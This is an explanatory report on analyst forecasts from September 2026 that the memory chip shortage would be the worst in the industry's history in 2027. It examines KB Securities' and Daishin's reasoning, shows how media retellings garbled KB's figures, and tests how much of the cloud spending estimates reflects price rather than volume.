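# Analyst forecasts in September 2026 of a historic memory chip shortage in 2027

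## Memory chips and the shortage up to September 2026

Memory chips are semiconductors that store data in computers, phones and servers. A few companies make most of them, and from the second half of 2025 those companies could not meet demand. Firms building data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) ordered far more memory than the manufacturers had planned for, and prices multiplied within a year. In September 2026 several analysts, including the South Korean brokerage KB Securities, forecast that supply in 2027 would be the tightest in the industry's history.

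### The chips and their makers

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is a computer's working memory, sold in shops as RAM. Each cell has one transistor and one capacitor, which stores a single bit as an electrical charge. The data are lost when the power goes off. Micron's *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report of the largest American manufacturer, describes the main varieties. DDR, now in its fifth generation (DDR5), is used in PCs and servers, LPDDR is a low-power version used mainly in phones, and GDDR is used in graphics cards. Most server DRAM comes in modules called RDIMMs.

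High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also a type of DRAM. Manufacturers stack several DRAM chips and join them with connections that run vertically through the silicon, so that data move faster and with less power. HBM sits beside the processor in AI accelerators such as Nvidia's. Production of the HBM4 generation was growing in 2026. The industry calls all other DRAM "conventional DRAM". HBM and conventional DRAM compete for the same silicon wafers, which causes much of the shortage.

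NAND flash keeps its contents without power and stores a lot of data at low cost, which suits it to phones and solid-state drives (SSDs). An SSD combines NAND chips with a controller and the software that runs it.

Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea, together with Micron, take about 90% of DRAM revenue and hold the entire HBM market. Their combined share of DRAM revenue was 91.5% in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm whose surveys supply most of the price figures in this field. Evertiq, an electronics trade publication, reported TrendForce's later figures of 87.6% for the second quarter of 2026 in *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) and 87.1% for the third in *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Most of the lost share went to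 CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer whose share doubled from 5% to 10% between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

| Share of revenue | DRAM, Q3 2025 | DRAM, Q2 2026 | DRAM, Q3 2026 | HBM, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 32.6% | 39.4% | 37.8% | 33% |
| SK hynix | 33.2% | 24.9% | 28.7% | 50% |
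| Micron | 25.7% | 23.3% | 20.6% | 18% |

(The DRAM columns are TrendForce's figures and the HBM column is Counterpoint Research's, which rounding takes slightly over 100%.)

These shares measure revenue and are a poor guide to volume. SK hynix's share fell in the second quarter of 2026 even though its DRAM revenue rose 37.9% in three months. HBM made up a larger part of its shipments than of its rivals', which slowed the growth of its average price. HBM had long been by far the most expensive memory, but during this shortage the price of ordinary server DRAM was catching up.

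The NAND flash business is less concentrated than DRAM. TrendForce's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026) puts Samsung first in the second quarter of 2026 with 29.3% of revenue, followed by SK hynix, Micron, the Japanese firm Kioxia (13.6%) and SanDisk. The top three also control DRAM, and they choose which of the two products to invest in.

### Contract prices and spot prices

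Most memory is sold under contracts between a manufacturer and a large buyer, such as a PC maker, a phone brand, or one of the cloud companies that run the biggest data centres, like Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The *FAQ* of DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price service, defines the contract price as the price a buyer and seller agree on for a specific amount of memory over a specific future period. DRAMeXchange estimates this price by surveying both buyers and sellers. It excludes special deals that manufacturers make with a small group of strategic customers. This omission matters in 2026 because the largest cloud companies are the sort of customer likely to get such deals.

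The spot price is what someone pays today for a small lot. DRAMeXchange estimates that only about 5–10% of DRAM output reaches the spot market, though the estimate is undated and may be some years old. The buyers are mainly module makers such as Kingston and ADATA, which turn chips into finished RAM sticks. They trade alongside brokers and distributors. The spot price is normally above the contract price in a shortage and drops below it in a glut, sometimes to less than the cost of production, as holders of surplus stock try to sell it.

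Spot and contract prices can move very differently. Between the start of September and 19 November 2025, the spot price of a standard DDR5 chip rose 307%, according to TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2025), while contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% over the whole second half of the year. In spring 2026, spot and retail prices fell but contract prices did not. Tom's Hardware reported that the spot price of a common DDR4 chip, which had climbed from about $3.20 to more than $74 in a year, slipped roughly 5% in a month. PC Gamer relayed TrendForce's finding that shop prices for DDR5 kits were falling sharply in the United States, Europe and China. A dip in the spot price is therefore an early hint that market sentiment is changing, but fairly weak evidence of what a cloud company pays.

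Contracts also changed during the shortage. Buyers used to fix a price for six to twelve months, and any renegotiation moved it within a band of about 10%. Tom's Hardware found that suppliers came to prefer terms of a quarter or even a month, and that some introduced "post-settlement" pricing, in which the customer pays the agreed price on delivery and, at the end of the term, an adjustment to match the market price. These changes shifted the risk of a price rise from seller to buyer. From the second quarter of 2026, however, some large customers signed multi-year agreements, a few of them with price ceilings.

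### Why memory swings between glut and shortage

One maker's DDR5 chip does the same work as another's because both follow the same industry standards, so buyers choose on price and availability, as they do with copper or soybeans. Competing on price tends to thin margins. The market is also cyclical because demand can change within a quarter, while building a memory factory and bringing it to full production takes an estimated three to five years (Deloitte, 2026).

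*Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026), a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the memory industry's cycle of boom and bust. A new kind of computer or service arrives that needs much more memory than the old one. Manufacturers run down their stocks, after which only the price can adjust. Profits soar, every manufacturer invests at about the same time, and the new factories open a few years later into a market that may have cooled. Because the money has already been spent, a factory loses less by running than by standing idle as long as its chips sell for more than the cash cost of making them, so output stays high while prices collapse.

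Technical progress makes the glut worse because manufacturers keep moving to finer production processes, which fit more bits on each wafer, even when demand weakens. Samsung's newest process yields about 70% more bits per wafer than one from two generations earlier. But these upgrades matter less than they once did. DRAM density only about doubled over the past decade, compared with a hundredfold gain per decade in the best years, so supply now depends more on building factories and less on shrinking the cells.

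The first boom that Patel and colleagues revisit began in 1993, when Windows raised the memory in a typical PC from 1–2 megabytes to 4–8. Leading suppliers earned gross margins well above 50%. In 1995 and 1996 companies announced about 50 new factories, supply outgrew demand, and prices fell by more than 60%. Smartphones and early cloud computing set off another boom around 2010, but by November 2010 the contract price of one standard chip type had fallen about 46% from its peak earlier that year. The server boom of 2017 and 2018 ended the same way. Patel and colleagues conclude that past booms tended to peak and reverse within one or two years. Each bust also removed some competitors, reducing the number of significant DRAM makers from about 20 in the mid-1990s to three or four.

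During the pandemic boom, buyers afraid of running out placed double and triple orders. Manufacturers could no longer tell real need from panic, a problem for any forecast of demand. Prices peaked in 2021. According to Fortune (2023), by January 2023 Samsung and its rivals were losing money on every chip they produced, and inventories had more than tripled to three or four months' supply. Micron and SK hynix cut their investment. "This downturn has proved everybody was wrong," said Avril Wu, a senior analyst at TrendForce. Less than a year earlier, memory companies had assured investors that better discipline and new customers in 5G and cloud services had made the industry's booms and busts less severe.

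That history is a reason for caution about the market research firm IDC's claim, in *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), that "this time is different". IDC's reason, which did not apply in 2022, was that manufacturers were moving capacity from consumer memory to AI memory, perhaps permanently. Patel and colleagues also expected a larger and longer boom than any before. Both may well be right, but the shift in capacity only explains why the shortage could last longer than usual. It doesn't show what will happen once the new factories are running.

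### From autumn 2025 to September 2026

Early in the shortage, in late September 2025, the three big manufacturers were giving most of their advanced capacity to HBM and high-end server DRAM, which left less for PCs, phones and other consumer goods. Some American cloud companies planned to start buying for 2026 early, in the last quarter of 2025, and were not very concerned about price. TrendForce's *DRAM Prices to Continue Rising in 4Q25* (2025) therefore forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise 8–13% in that quarter.

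Five weeks later TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the figure to 18–23%. By 26 November the firm was forecasting 45–50% and described the manufacturers' stocks as almost depleted. According to a TrendForce analysis carried in I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*, companies had installed more AI servers than expected, and the cloud companies responded by enlarging their stocks of DDR5 and planning purchases for both 2026 and 2027. Part of the surge was therefore stockpiling, as it had been in the pandemic. Forecasts in this market can also miss by a wide margin. TrendForce, the best-known price forecaster in the business, published its first estimate only a week before the quarter began and more than quadrupled it within nine weeks.

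Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by a record 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026, and TrendForce expected them to rise another 58–63% in the second, according to Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%* (2026). NAND flash prices rose by around 60% in the first quarter and were forecast to rise another 70–75% in the second. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast much smaller increases for the third quarter, of 13–18% for conventional DRAM and 10–15% for NAND. If the forecasts were accurate, compounding the DRAM increases from the fourth quarter of 2025 onward puts the contract price in the third quarter of 2026 at about five times its level a year earlier.

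Server memory, the kind cloud companies buy most, had the largest price increases. According to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), published on 25 August, contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce expected them to rise about another 270% over 2026. Together, these increases would make server DRAM about six times as expensive at the end of 2026 as in mid-2025. For data-centre SSDs, the increases were 35% in the second half of 2025 and a forecast 235% over 2026, which would make them about four and a half times as expensive.

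Prices also rose for ordinary buyers. A 32GB kit of DDR5, enough for a good gaming PC, cost around $100 in September 2025 and well over $400 in August 2026, according to PCGamesN's *RAM prices will stay high* (2026). Phone makers had limited room to absorb the increase. IDC estimated that memory already made up 15–20% of the cost of components in a mid-range phone before the worst of the price rises.

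Deloitte attributed the growth in memory sales mainly to higher prices, since the volume shipped had increased only slightly. Those prices greatly increased manufacturers' revenue. Micron's DRAM revenue was $28.6 billion for its entire 2025 financial year, which ended that August, and it took in $36 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

By September 2026 the boom was about a year old, and price rises had slowed. Earlier booms had often begun to falter at about that point. TrendForce attributed the slowdown to PC and phone makers reaching the limit of what they could pay, and to long-term agreements covering part of the server market, but it still described server DRAM as undersupplied. New factories would bring little relief before late 2027, and Deloitte did not expect manufacturers' current investment to yield new supply until 2029 or 2030. A buyer planning for 2027 could read the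 slower price rises as the first sign of another downturn, or as a pause while data centre demand continued to outgrow supply. The September 2026 forecasts addressed whether memory would be easier or harder to get in 2027.

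## What analysts forecast in September 2026

The most widely repeated forecast came on 7 September from Kim Dong-won, head of research at the South Korean brokerage KB Securities, who expected the memory market in 2027 to face "the tightest supply environment in history". Two days later Hyungkeun Ryu of Daishin Securities, another South Korean brokerage, forecast a more severe shortage in 2027 than in 2026. Both analysts write for investors in Samsung and SK hynix, and both considered the two companies' shares far too cheap.

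### The KB Securities report

The fullest account in English is Financial News' *Shares Down 38%, but There Will Be No Supply Next Year* (2026). Kim expected the big cloud companies to spend $1.3 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2027, 60% more than in 2026. He argued that spending would grow because AI had begun to earn these companies money directly, through cloud AI services, charges per token (a small piece of text that a language model processes), AI agents and model hosting. He estimated that memory would take 57% of the spending, up from 14% in 2025 and 40% in 2026.

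At 57%, memory would cost the cloud companies more than everything else in their AI budgets combined. TrendForce's estimate for 2027 was higher, at 68%. In *Unprecedented Semiconductor Shortage Expected Next Year*, the E-Daily reporter Kim Kyung-eun (2026) writes that TrendForce based this on growth in HBM4, in the server DRAM that works with ordinary processors (CPUs), and in the SSDs that data centres need for inference (running finished models for users).

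Kim Dong-won wrote that HBM4 uses three times as much wafer capacity as conventional DRAM, which would increase competition for wafers. He projected that demand for DRAM and NAND, measured in bits, would grow over 10 percentage points faster than supply in 2027. AI servers would absorb DDR5 and data-centre SSDs as well as HBM, spreading the shortage across the whole memory market. Inventories at Samsung and SK hynix had already fallen below 10 days' worth by the third quarter of 2026. Kim concluded that the memory available for sale could run out in 2027.

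That last claim probably means that a buyer without a contract might find nothing for sale, because contract customers would have claimed the output in advance. Samsung and SK hynix would still be producing at full capacity. A KB note of 27 July supports this reading. *Samsung Plummets 33%, INICS Corporation Falls 41%* (Kim Kyung-eun, 2026; the translated headline garbles SK hynix's name) reports that in the note, the analyst expected American technology companies to expand their long-term agreements from 2027. Manufacturers would allocate new output to those agreements first, and phone and PC makers would get much less.

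The July note also included the claim that 2027 would bring the tightest supply in the industry's history, so the claim in the September headline was already six weeks old. Kim seems to have added the figure for stocks and the $1.3 trillion, which he described as a sharp upward revision of expected spending.

### How the forecast travelled

The forecast reached a broad consumer readership on 10 September, in TechRadar's *The memory chip market is heading toward a severe shortage*. Its writer, Darren Allan, got the story from Wccftech, a PC hardware site, which got it from the South Korean outlet Business Korea, whose source was KB. Allan called the figure for stocks a "rumor", although it was an estimate in a research report by a named analyst. He also presented forecast spending as money already spent when he wrote that AI infrastructure investment was up 60% to $1.3 trillion. KB's figures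 imply only about $810 billion for 2026.

Business Korea does not seem to have introduced the worst errors, since the Chinese trade site 芯智讯 described the gap between the growth rates correctly when it retold Business Korea's article in *三星、SK海力士库存不足10天，明年将“无货可卖”？* (2026). The retelling gives memory's share of spending for 2025 and 2027 but omits the 40% for 2026, so readers can't tell that KB forecast more than half of the rise for 2026, which was already under way.

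Other outlets changed the figures within hours. IT Home, a Chinese technology site, misreported the difference between growth rates as a supply shortfall of over 10%, and a finance portal reprinted the item on the afternoon of 7 September (金融界's *韩券商KB Securities：三星电子、SK海力士内存库存已不足10天* (2026)). Less than an hour after the reprint, Jin (2026) repeated the error in *Samsung и SK hynix почти остались без запасов памяти* for the Russian site iXBT, citing IT Home. Jin also attributed the $1.3 trillion to unnamed people in the industry and described the memory chips as chips for data storage.

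The difference matters because a gap between growth rates shows only how much a shortage worsens over a year. The size of the shortage also depends on how much demand manufacturers were failing to meet at the start. Two large Chinese financial news services made a milder version of the same mistake. Securities Times (证券时报), in *库存不足10天，两大巨头告急* (2026), and Cailian Press (财联社), in *韩国券商警告：三星电子和SK海力士内存库存降至不足10天供应量* (2026), left out the word "growth" and said demand would exceed supply by more than 10 percentage points. It is unclear what those points would be a percentage of.

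卜's *韩国券商：三星、SK海力士存储芯片库存不足10天，明年或现史上最严重短缺*, published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, dated the spending shares a year too early, putting the 14%, 40% and 57% in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and TrendForce's 68% also in 2026. Those dates imply that memory already takes more than half of AI spending, and they leave out KB's forecast for 2027. A report by International Finance News, which the same finance portal reprinted as 金融界's *AI基建投资激增，三星、SK海力士存储芯片库存告急* (2026), has both the growth gap and the years right. The Korean press is still a safer source for KB's numbers than versions two or three steps removed.

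### Daishin and other forecasters

Ryu presented his 9 September forecast as a reaffirmation of an earlier one. According to Financial News' *Earnings Outlook Lowered, Yet “Samsung Electronics at 560,000 Won”* (2026), the forecast rests on the expectation that slow factory start-ups and changes in manufacturing process and product mix would limit growth in global DRAM output to a little over 20% in 2027, which would not keep up with demand.

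According to that article, one customer had reportedly asked for more than 40 billion gigabits (Gb) of HBM for 2028, or about 5 billion gigabytes. That is about 9% more than the entire industry's estimated 2026 shipments of 36.6 billion Gb. Some customers also asked for contracts longer than five years.

The request is weaker evidence than it looks. Financial News attributes it to "the securities industry" and does not name the customer. The comparison is also between demand in 2028 and supply in 2026, and manufacturers are expanding HBM output quickly in the meantime. A request does not commit the customer to buy, and Ryu himself warned that customers tend to overstate their needs when capacity is short. The figure does show that at least one very large buyer expected to be competing for HBM in 2028.

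According to Digital Today's *memory chip inventories hit bottom supply shortages deepen*, Daishin had earlier warned that too much investment could sharply raise output in 2027, when Micron's first Idaho plant and the first phase of SK hynix's Yongin site were due to start operating. The brokerage expected output in 2026 to grow by only 20% for DRAM and 17% for NAND, and judged that the three big DRAM makers had sold out their capacity for the year. Ryu's growth figure for 2027 is barely higher than the one for 2026, so by September Daishin no longer expected the new plants to change the balance of supply and demand in 2027.

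Other forecasters published figures in the same months, mostly for revenue. Mehdi Hosseini of Susquehanna, an American investment firm, told clients on 8 September that memory would account for more than half of all semiconductor revenue (Financial News, *Memory maintains its status as the king of the semiconductor industry*, 2026). Gartner, a technology research firm, had forecast a share of 54% for 2026, which Choi (2026) covered on 26 August. That would make 2026 the first year in which memory outsold all other chips combined, and Gartner expected memory revenue to keep growing in 2027.

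In June, Counterpoint Research forecast that the memory market would grow 39%, from $1.09 trillion in 2026 to $1.52 trillion in 2027, according to Korea Economic Daily's *Nvidia’s HBM Push Opens Door to $1.52 Trillion Memory Market Next Year*. Song (2026), in *AI-Driven Memory Supercycle Continues*, adds that Counterpoint was confident of growth only through the first half of 2027 and thought prices might adjust after that. IDC (2026) expected the imbalance between supply and demand to last beyond 2027 in key segments.

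These forecasts only partly support KB's picture of a strong market. Revenue can grow by 39% through higher prices even if the number of bits sold doesn't change. Only IDC, KB and Daishin made direct claims about the balance of supply and demand in 2027, and only KB called it the tightest in history.

### The purpose of a brokerage note

A brokerage buys and sells shares for clients and earns commission on the trades. Its analysts write notes to help clients decide what to trade. These notes usually include a profit forecast and a recommendation, and often a target price, which is the price the analysts expect the share to reach. Journalists like the notes because they come out quickly and are full of numbers, but an industry forecast in a note usually serves to support a conclusion about a share.

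Kim concluded that investors should buy Samsung and SK hynix, his "top picks" in the semiconductor sector. He said their shares had fallen 38% from the highs of the previous three months, to about three times the yearly profit per share he expected for 2027, a price-earnings ratio of about three. Shares rarely stay that cheap unless investors expect profits to fall, and memory companies' profits have collapsed after every earlier boom. Kim expected a historic shortage to bring record profits for three years instead, and his case for the shares depends heavily on that forecast.

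Some of the numbers in the case were rounded in its favour. Kim Kyung-eun reported in September that KB estimated the ratio at 3.8 for Samsung and 3.5 for SK hynix, so "about three" understates both. 财联社 put Samsung nearly 28% below its high and SK hynix nearly 40% below, so KB's single figure of 38% fits SK hynix much better than Samsung. 财联社 linked the falls to a wider drop in memory shares and to heavy borrowing by investors in the South Korean market.

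Ryu had the same kind of interest. His target prices of 560,000 won for Samsung and 3.2 million won for SK hynix were 107% and 72% above the closing prices on 9 September. He kept them even though he lowered his forecast of Samsung's third-quarter operating profit from 110 trillion won to 105.5 trillion, and SK hynix's from 77 trillion to 74.7 trillion. He cut the forecasts because the won had strengthened, which reduces the value in won of sales made in dollars.

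Brokers have reasons to lean towards optimism. Their analysts need access to company managers, who may be less forthcoming with a critic, and a recommendation to buy interests every client, while advice to sell mainly interests those who already own the share. Even so, Wallstreetcn reported on 11 August 2026 that several South Korean brokerages had cut their target prices for the two companies, in one case by more than 30%, as fears grew that the memory boom had peaked. KB was still optimistic in September, after some of its competitors had become less so.

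### KB's record

KB's price and profit forecasts from autumn 2025 were far too low, which suggests that its interest in the shares had not made it exaggerate. On 17 October 2025, KB expected DRAM prices to rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix Set for Unprecedented Growth Trajectory in 2026-2027*. By late November, TrendForce was forecasting a rise of 45–50%. The Asia Business Daily also reported that on 30 September 2025 KB projected a combined yearly operating profit of 109.4 trillion won for Samsung and SK hynix. A year later, Daishin expected Samsung alone to earn nearly that much in a single quarter.

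In October, KB correctly expected prices to keep rising into 2026, because the three big DRAM makers held less than three weeks of stock on average, lower than in the boom of 2017 and 2018. Kim Dong-won was more emphatic on 10 December. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix Named Top Semiconductor Picks for 2026* reports his estimate that manufacturers were meeting only about 60% of customers' DRAM demand, and less than half of server DRAM demand. He expected server DRAM supply to grow about half as fast as demand in 2026, and forecast steep price increases.

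DRAM contract prices nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, and DRAM and NAND prices both rose by more than 50% in the second quarter, according to *Q2 Memory Market Forecast at 350 Trillion* (Song, 2026).

It is less clear how much credit KB deserves for this, because many other analysts expected something similar. In January, S&P Global (2026) published an analyst consensus that Samsung's revenue per bit from conventional DRAM would rise 116% in 2026. KB had also been forecasting shortages for some time. The Asia Business Daily reported on 31 March 2025 that Kim expected demand for DRAM and NAND to exceed supply from the second quarter of that year, somewhat before the shortage took hold. His top picks were already Samsung and SK hynix in a note of 19 September 2025, which The Asia Business Daily also covered. All of these forecasts fall within one upswing, during which an analyst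 who predicted a shortage in every note would look good, so they are little evidence of whether KB would recognise the end of it.

KB has also erred in the companies' favour. In December 2025 Kim expected Samsung and SK hynix together to take more than 75% of the DRAM market in 2026. By TrendForce's figures, they took 64.3% of revenue in the second quarter and 66.5% in the third. In July 2026 he forecast that memory prices would rise by at least 30% in the third quarter, about twice what TrendForce expected. DRAM revenue grew by 24.5% that quarter, so average DRAM prices could have risen 30% only if manufacturers had shipped fewer bits than in the previous quarter. That would be surprising, because factories were running at full capacity and customers were short of memory. KB's July forecast looks too high now that price rises have slowed, although its earlier price forecasts were too low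 as the boom accelerated.

KB predicted share prices less well than it predicted the shortage. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix Have Only Risen Halfway*, from June 2026, quotes an analyst named Kim who thought the shares had made less than half of their potential gains. This is probably Kim Dong-won, since his four recommended companies are the same as KB's in July. By 27 July, Samsung's shares had fallen 33% in a month and SK hynix's 41%. KB attributed the drop to nervous investors and kept both companies among its top picks. The shares fell even as the shortage grew, so KB's success in predicting the shortage is a poor reason to trust its valuations of the companies. KB's record makes its 2027 forecast reasonably credible on the direction of the memory market, but much less so on the size of the change.

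## The demand estimate: cloud spending and memory's share of it

KB's case for a shortage starts with the budgets of the big cloud companies. These companies report their capital expenditure, which covers lasting assets such as land, buildings, power equipment and servers, and tell investors roughly what they plan to spend next. An analyst adds up the plans, extends them by a year and multiplies the total by the share likely to go on memory. The analyst then divides the result by an expected price per bit to estimate how many bits the companies will buy, and compares that with what factories can make.

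The last step works badly when memory is scarce. Suppose a company wants 100 memory modules at $10 each, but a shortage leaves it with 80 at $20. It spends $1,600 instead of $1,000, although it gets less memory. A growing bill is therefore a poor guide to how many bits buyers want. Some forecasters count physical quantities instead. Patel and colleagues compare each factory's output with each end market's needs, one type of memory at a time. KB did forecast a gap in bits, but most of its evidence for strong demand was about money.

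### Forecasts of cloud spending

KB's 2027 total of $1.3 trillion roughly matches the one in TrendForce's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026), published five weeks earlier, but the two forecasts start from different 2026 figures. TrendForce expected growth of nearly 50% from $886.7 billion, while KB expected 60% from about $812 billion. TrendForce's figures cover nine companies: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the United States, and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in China.

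The two estimates may also measure different things. TrendForce counts all capital expenditure, which for Amazon includes warehouses, while KB described its figure as investment in AI infrastructure. KB may also have counted fewer companies. The five American firms account for just under $800 billion of TrendForce's 2026 total, or nearly 90%. In July, according to Kim Kyung-eun, KB assumed AI investment of $800 billion for 2026 and named only American companies. If KB left out the Chinese firms, its 2027 forecast was about a tenth higher than TrendForce's for the same companies.

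Other forecasts varied more. Bank of America expected spending of about $851 billion in 2026 and $1.15 trillion in 2027, a 35% rise, according to Euronext's *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage*. Deloitte's *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected* (2026) put 2026 spending above $1 trillion.

Forecasters had so far expected too little spending, and all of these estimates had been rising fast. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast more than $520 billion for 2026 from eight companies, not including ByteDance. By May 2026 the firm expected $830 billion from nine. On 25 August it raised its growth forecast for 2026 to 98%. *机构：全球云巨头资本支出明年暴增50% 近七成用于存储采购* (2026), a Cailian Press report carried by 东方财富网, put the new totals at $922 billion for 2026 and $1.383 trillion for 2027. The estimate for 2026 had grown by more than three-quarters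 in ten months, and the addition of ByteDance explains only part of that.

But the shortage itself caused some of the increase. Microsoft raised its spending plan to $190 billion, and TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) attributes roughly $25 billion of that to higher component prices. An analyst who treats the whole $190 billion as new demand is counting part of the effect of higher memory prices as a cause of them.

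### Why AI data centres need more memory

Demand is also likely to grow because an AI chip can only work as fast as data reaches it, so designers have been adding more HBM to each one. Somala estimates in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* that HBM rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025. The estimate covers chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, whose combined spending on HBM grew from about $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025.

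AI agents add to demand for ordinary server DRAM. An agent calls a language model repeatedly to carry out a task, and the work between calls (scheduling, preparing data, managing memory) runs on CPUs. Servers traditionally had one CPU for every eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run the model. TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) describes a move to one for every four, and Nvidia's NVL72 rack has one for every two. Each CPU needs its own DRAM. Nvidia's newer systems also use SOCAMM, a server memory module made with the low-power type of DRAM used in phones.

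Agents also work with long texts. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for everything it has read so far in the KV cache. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and a system that discards it must redo the calculations. HBM is too expensive to hold the whole cache and hard disks are too slow, so data centres are putting more of it on SSDs. TrendForce found that heavy users of agents consume up to four times as many tokens as before.

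Analysts disagree about how far buyers can cut their use of memory. Sanjeev Rana of the brokerage CLSA argues that phone and PC makers could always fit less memory until supply caught up, but that AI systems would perform much worse with less (reported in Lee, 2026, *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to benefit further from AI memory bottleneck*). TrendForce, however, expects some cloud companies to consider fitting less memory.

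Server shipments are forecast to grow more slowly than spending. The Taiwanese research institute MIC expected shipments of AI servers to rise 17.8% in 2027, to 5.4 million, and shipments of all servers to rise 12.4% (Lee, 2026, *AI computing power propels tech sector to US$30 trillion*). TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) forecasts higher growth in total server shipments, at 17% in 2026 and more in 2027. If MIC's forecast is right, most of a 50–60% rise in spending would have to come from larger or more expensive machines.

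### Memory's share of the spending

Estimates of how much of the money goes to memory differ by more than those of the total.

| Memory's share of spending | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | 47% | 68% |
| KB | 40% | 57% |
| CLSA | 35% | 48% |
| SemiAnalysis, used by Deloitte | about 30% | 36% |

The bottom row counts as one estimate because Deloitte took its figures for memory's share from SemiAnalysis. The Japanese bank MUFG's *Chart of the Day* (2026) put the share at about a third in May.

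The estimates differ partly because they were made at different times. SemiAnalysis made its estimate in April, when it expected DRAM prices to more than double over 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026). By late August, TrendForce expected server DRAM to end the year at about 3.7 times its starting price. The same quantity of memory takes up a much larger share of the budget at that price.

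The estimate also depends on the memory price used. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia pays much less for DRAM than cloud companies and the rest of the market do. Cloud companies get much of their memory inside Nvidia's systems, so an analyst who values all of it at the ordinary contract price will overstate what the manufacturers receive. The cloud companies may not benefit from Nvidia's lower price, since Nvidia can keep the difference.

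KB's estimate of memory's share is lower than TrendForce's, even though KB divides by a narrower total, AI infrastructure spending, which leaves out things like warehouses that contain almost no memory. The narrower total should have made KB's share higher, so the two firms must disagree about prices, quantities or both.

A rough calculation from data centre costs puts memory's share at about 15%, lower than any figure in the table. Deloitte estimates that servers make up about 60% of the $38 billion needed to build a typical one-gigawatt site, and that memory makes up about a quarter of the component cost of some high-end AI racks. The 15% comes from multiplying these two shares. The true share in 2026 was probably higher, because cloud companies also buy ordinary servers and storage, and memory prices rose after some of these costs were estimated. But a 68% share would require a very different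 data centre budget from the one Deloitte describes.

### How much of the increase is price

KB's figures imply that the cloud companies would spend about $325 billion on memory in 2026 (40% of $812 billion) and $741 billion in 2027 (57% of $1.3 trillion), 2.3 times as much. Financial News reports that KB expected the companies' AI investment to grow by $488 billion, and memory would account for $416 billion of that increase, or about 85%. Applying TrendForce's percentages for memory to the totals that Cailian Press gave implies memory spending of $433 billion in 2026 and $940 billion in 2027, 2.2 times as much.

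The amount of memory would grow far less than spending on it. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), the 25 August release that contains the shares, forecasts that the supply of server DRAM and HBM will grow 27% in bits in 2027. At 2026 prices, 27% more memory would raise the cloud companies' bill from $433 billion to about $550 billion. The remaining $390 billion, more than three-quarters of the total increase, would come from a higher cost per bit. KB's figures give nearly the same split.

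This is only an approximation, because TrendForce's 27% covers all buyers of server DRAM and HBM, not just nine companies, and leaves out SSDs, whose supply TrendForce expected to grow faster in 2027. The average cost per bit also rises when buyers shift towards HBM, even if no price changes. But even if the cloud companies bought 50% more bits of every kind, a higher cost per bit would still account for more than half of the increase.

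Much of the price rise was already in place. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) gives TrendForce's figures for the quarterly increases in server DDR5 contract prices during 2026: 93–98%, 53–58%, 13–18% and a forecast 3–8%. At the midpoints of these ranges, the price in the last quarter would be about 21% above the 2026 average, so buyers would pay about 21% more on average in 2027 even if prices stopped rising on 1 January.

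HBM4 contract prices, by contrast, were flat through 2026, but TrendForce expected HBM to become 70–140% more expensive in 2027. Zafar's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* attributes the expected increase to the fact that some kinds of DDR5 had come to earn manufacturers more per wafer than HBM. A manufacturer can now credibly tell Nvidia that it would rather make DDR5. This makes TrendForce's forecast of higher prices plausible, although the width of the range suggests that the outcome of the negotiations is uncertain.

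Most of the rise in memory's share of cloud spending comes from higher prices, and prices are high because memory is scarce. The rise therefore adds little independent evidence that the shortage will get worse, although KB presented it as a sign of how strong demand would be. Better evidence would be the number of servers that cloud companies plan to install and the amount of memory in each. KB's 60% growth in spending also partly reflects higher memory prices. If KB expected bits to grow about as fast as TrendForce did, roughly two-thirds of the extra $488 billion would pay for the higher cost of memory.

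### What would be left for everything else

TrendForce's figures imply that total spending will grow 50% while the share not going to memory shrinks from 53% to 32%. Spending on everything else, including processors, networking, buildings, cooling and power equipment, would then fall by about 9%, from $489 billion in 2026 to $443 billion in 2027. That would be strange in a year when TrendForce expected server shipments to grow faster than before.

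Other forecasts make that look unlikely. Gartner (2026) expected sales of all chips other than memory to rise 20% in 2027. If the cloud companies' non-memory spending grew at that rate, and their total spending reached $1.383 trillion, memory's share would be about 57%, the same as KB's estimate. In KB's figures, non-memory spending grows by about 15%. With CLSA's estimates of memory's share and 50% growth in total spending, it would grow by 20%.

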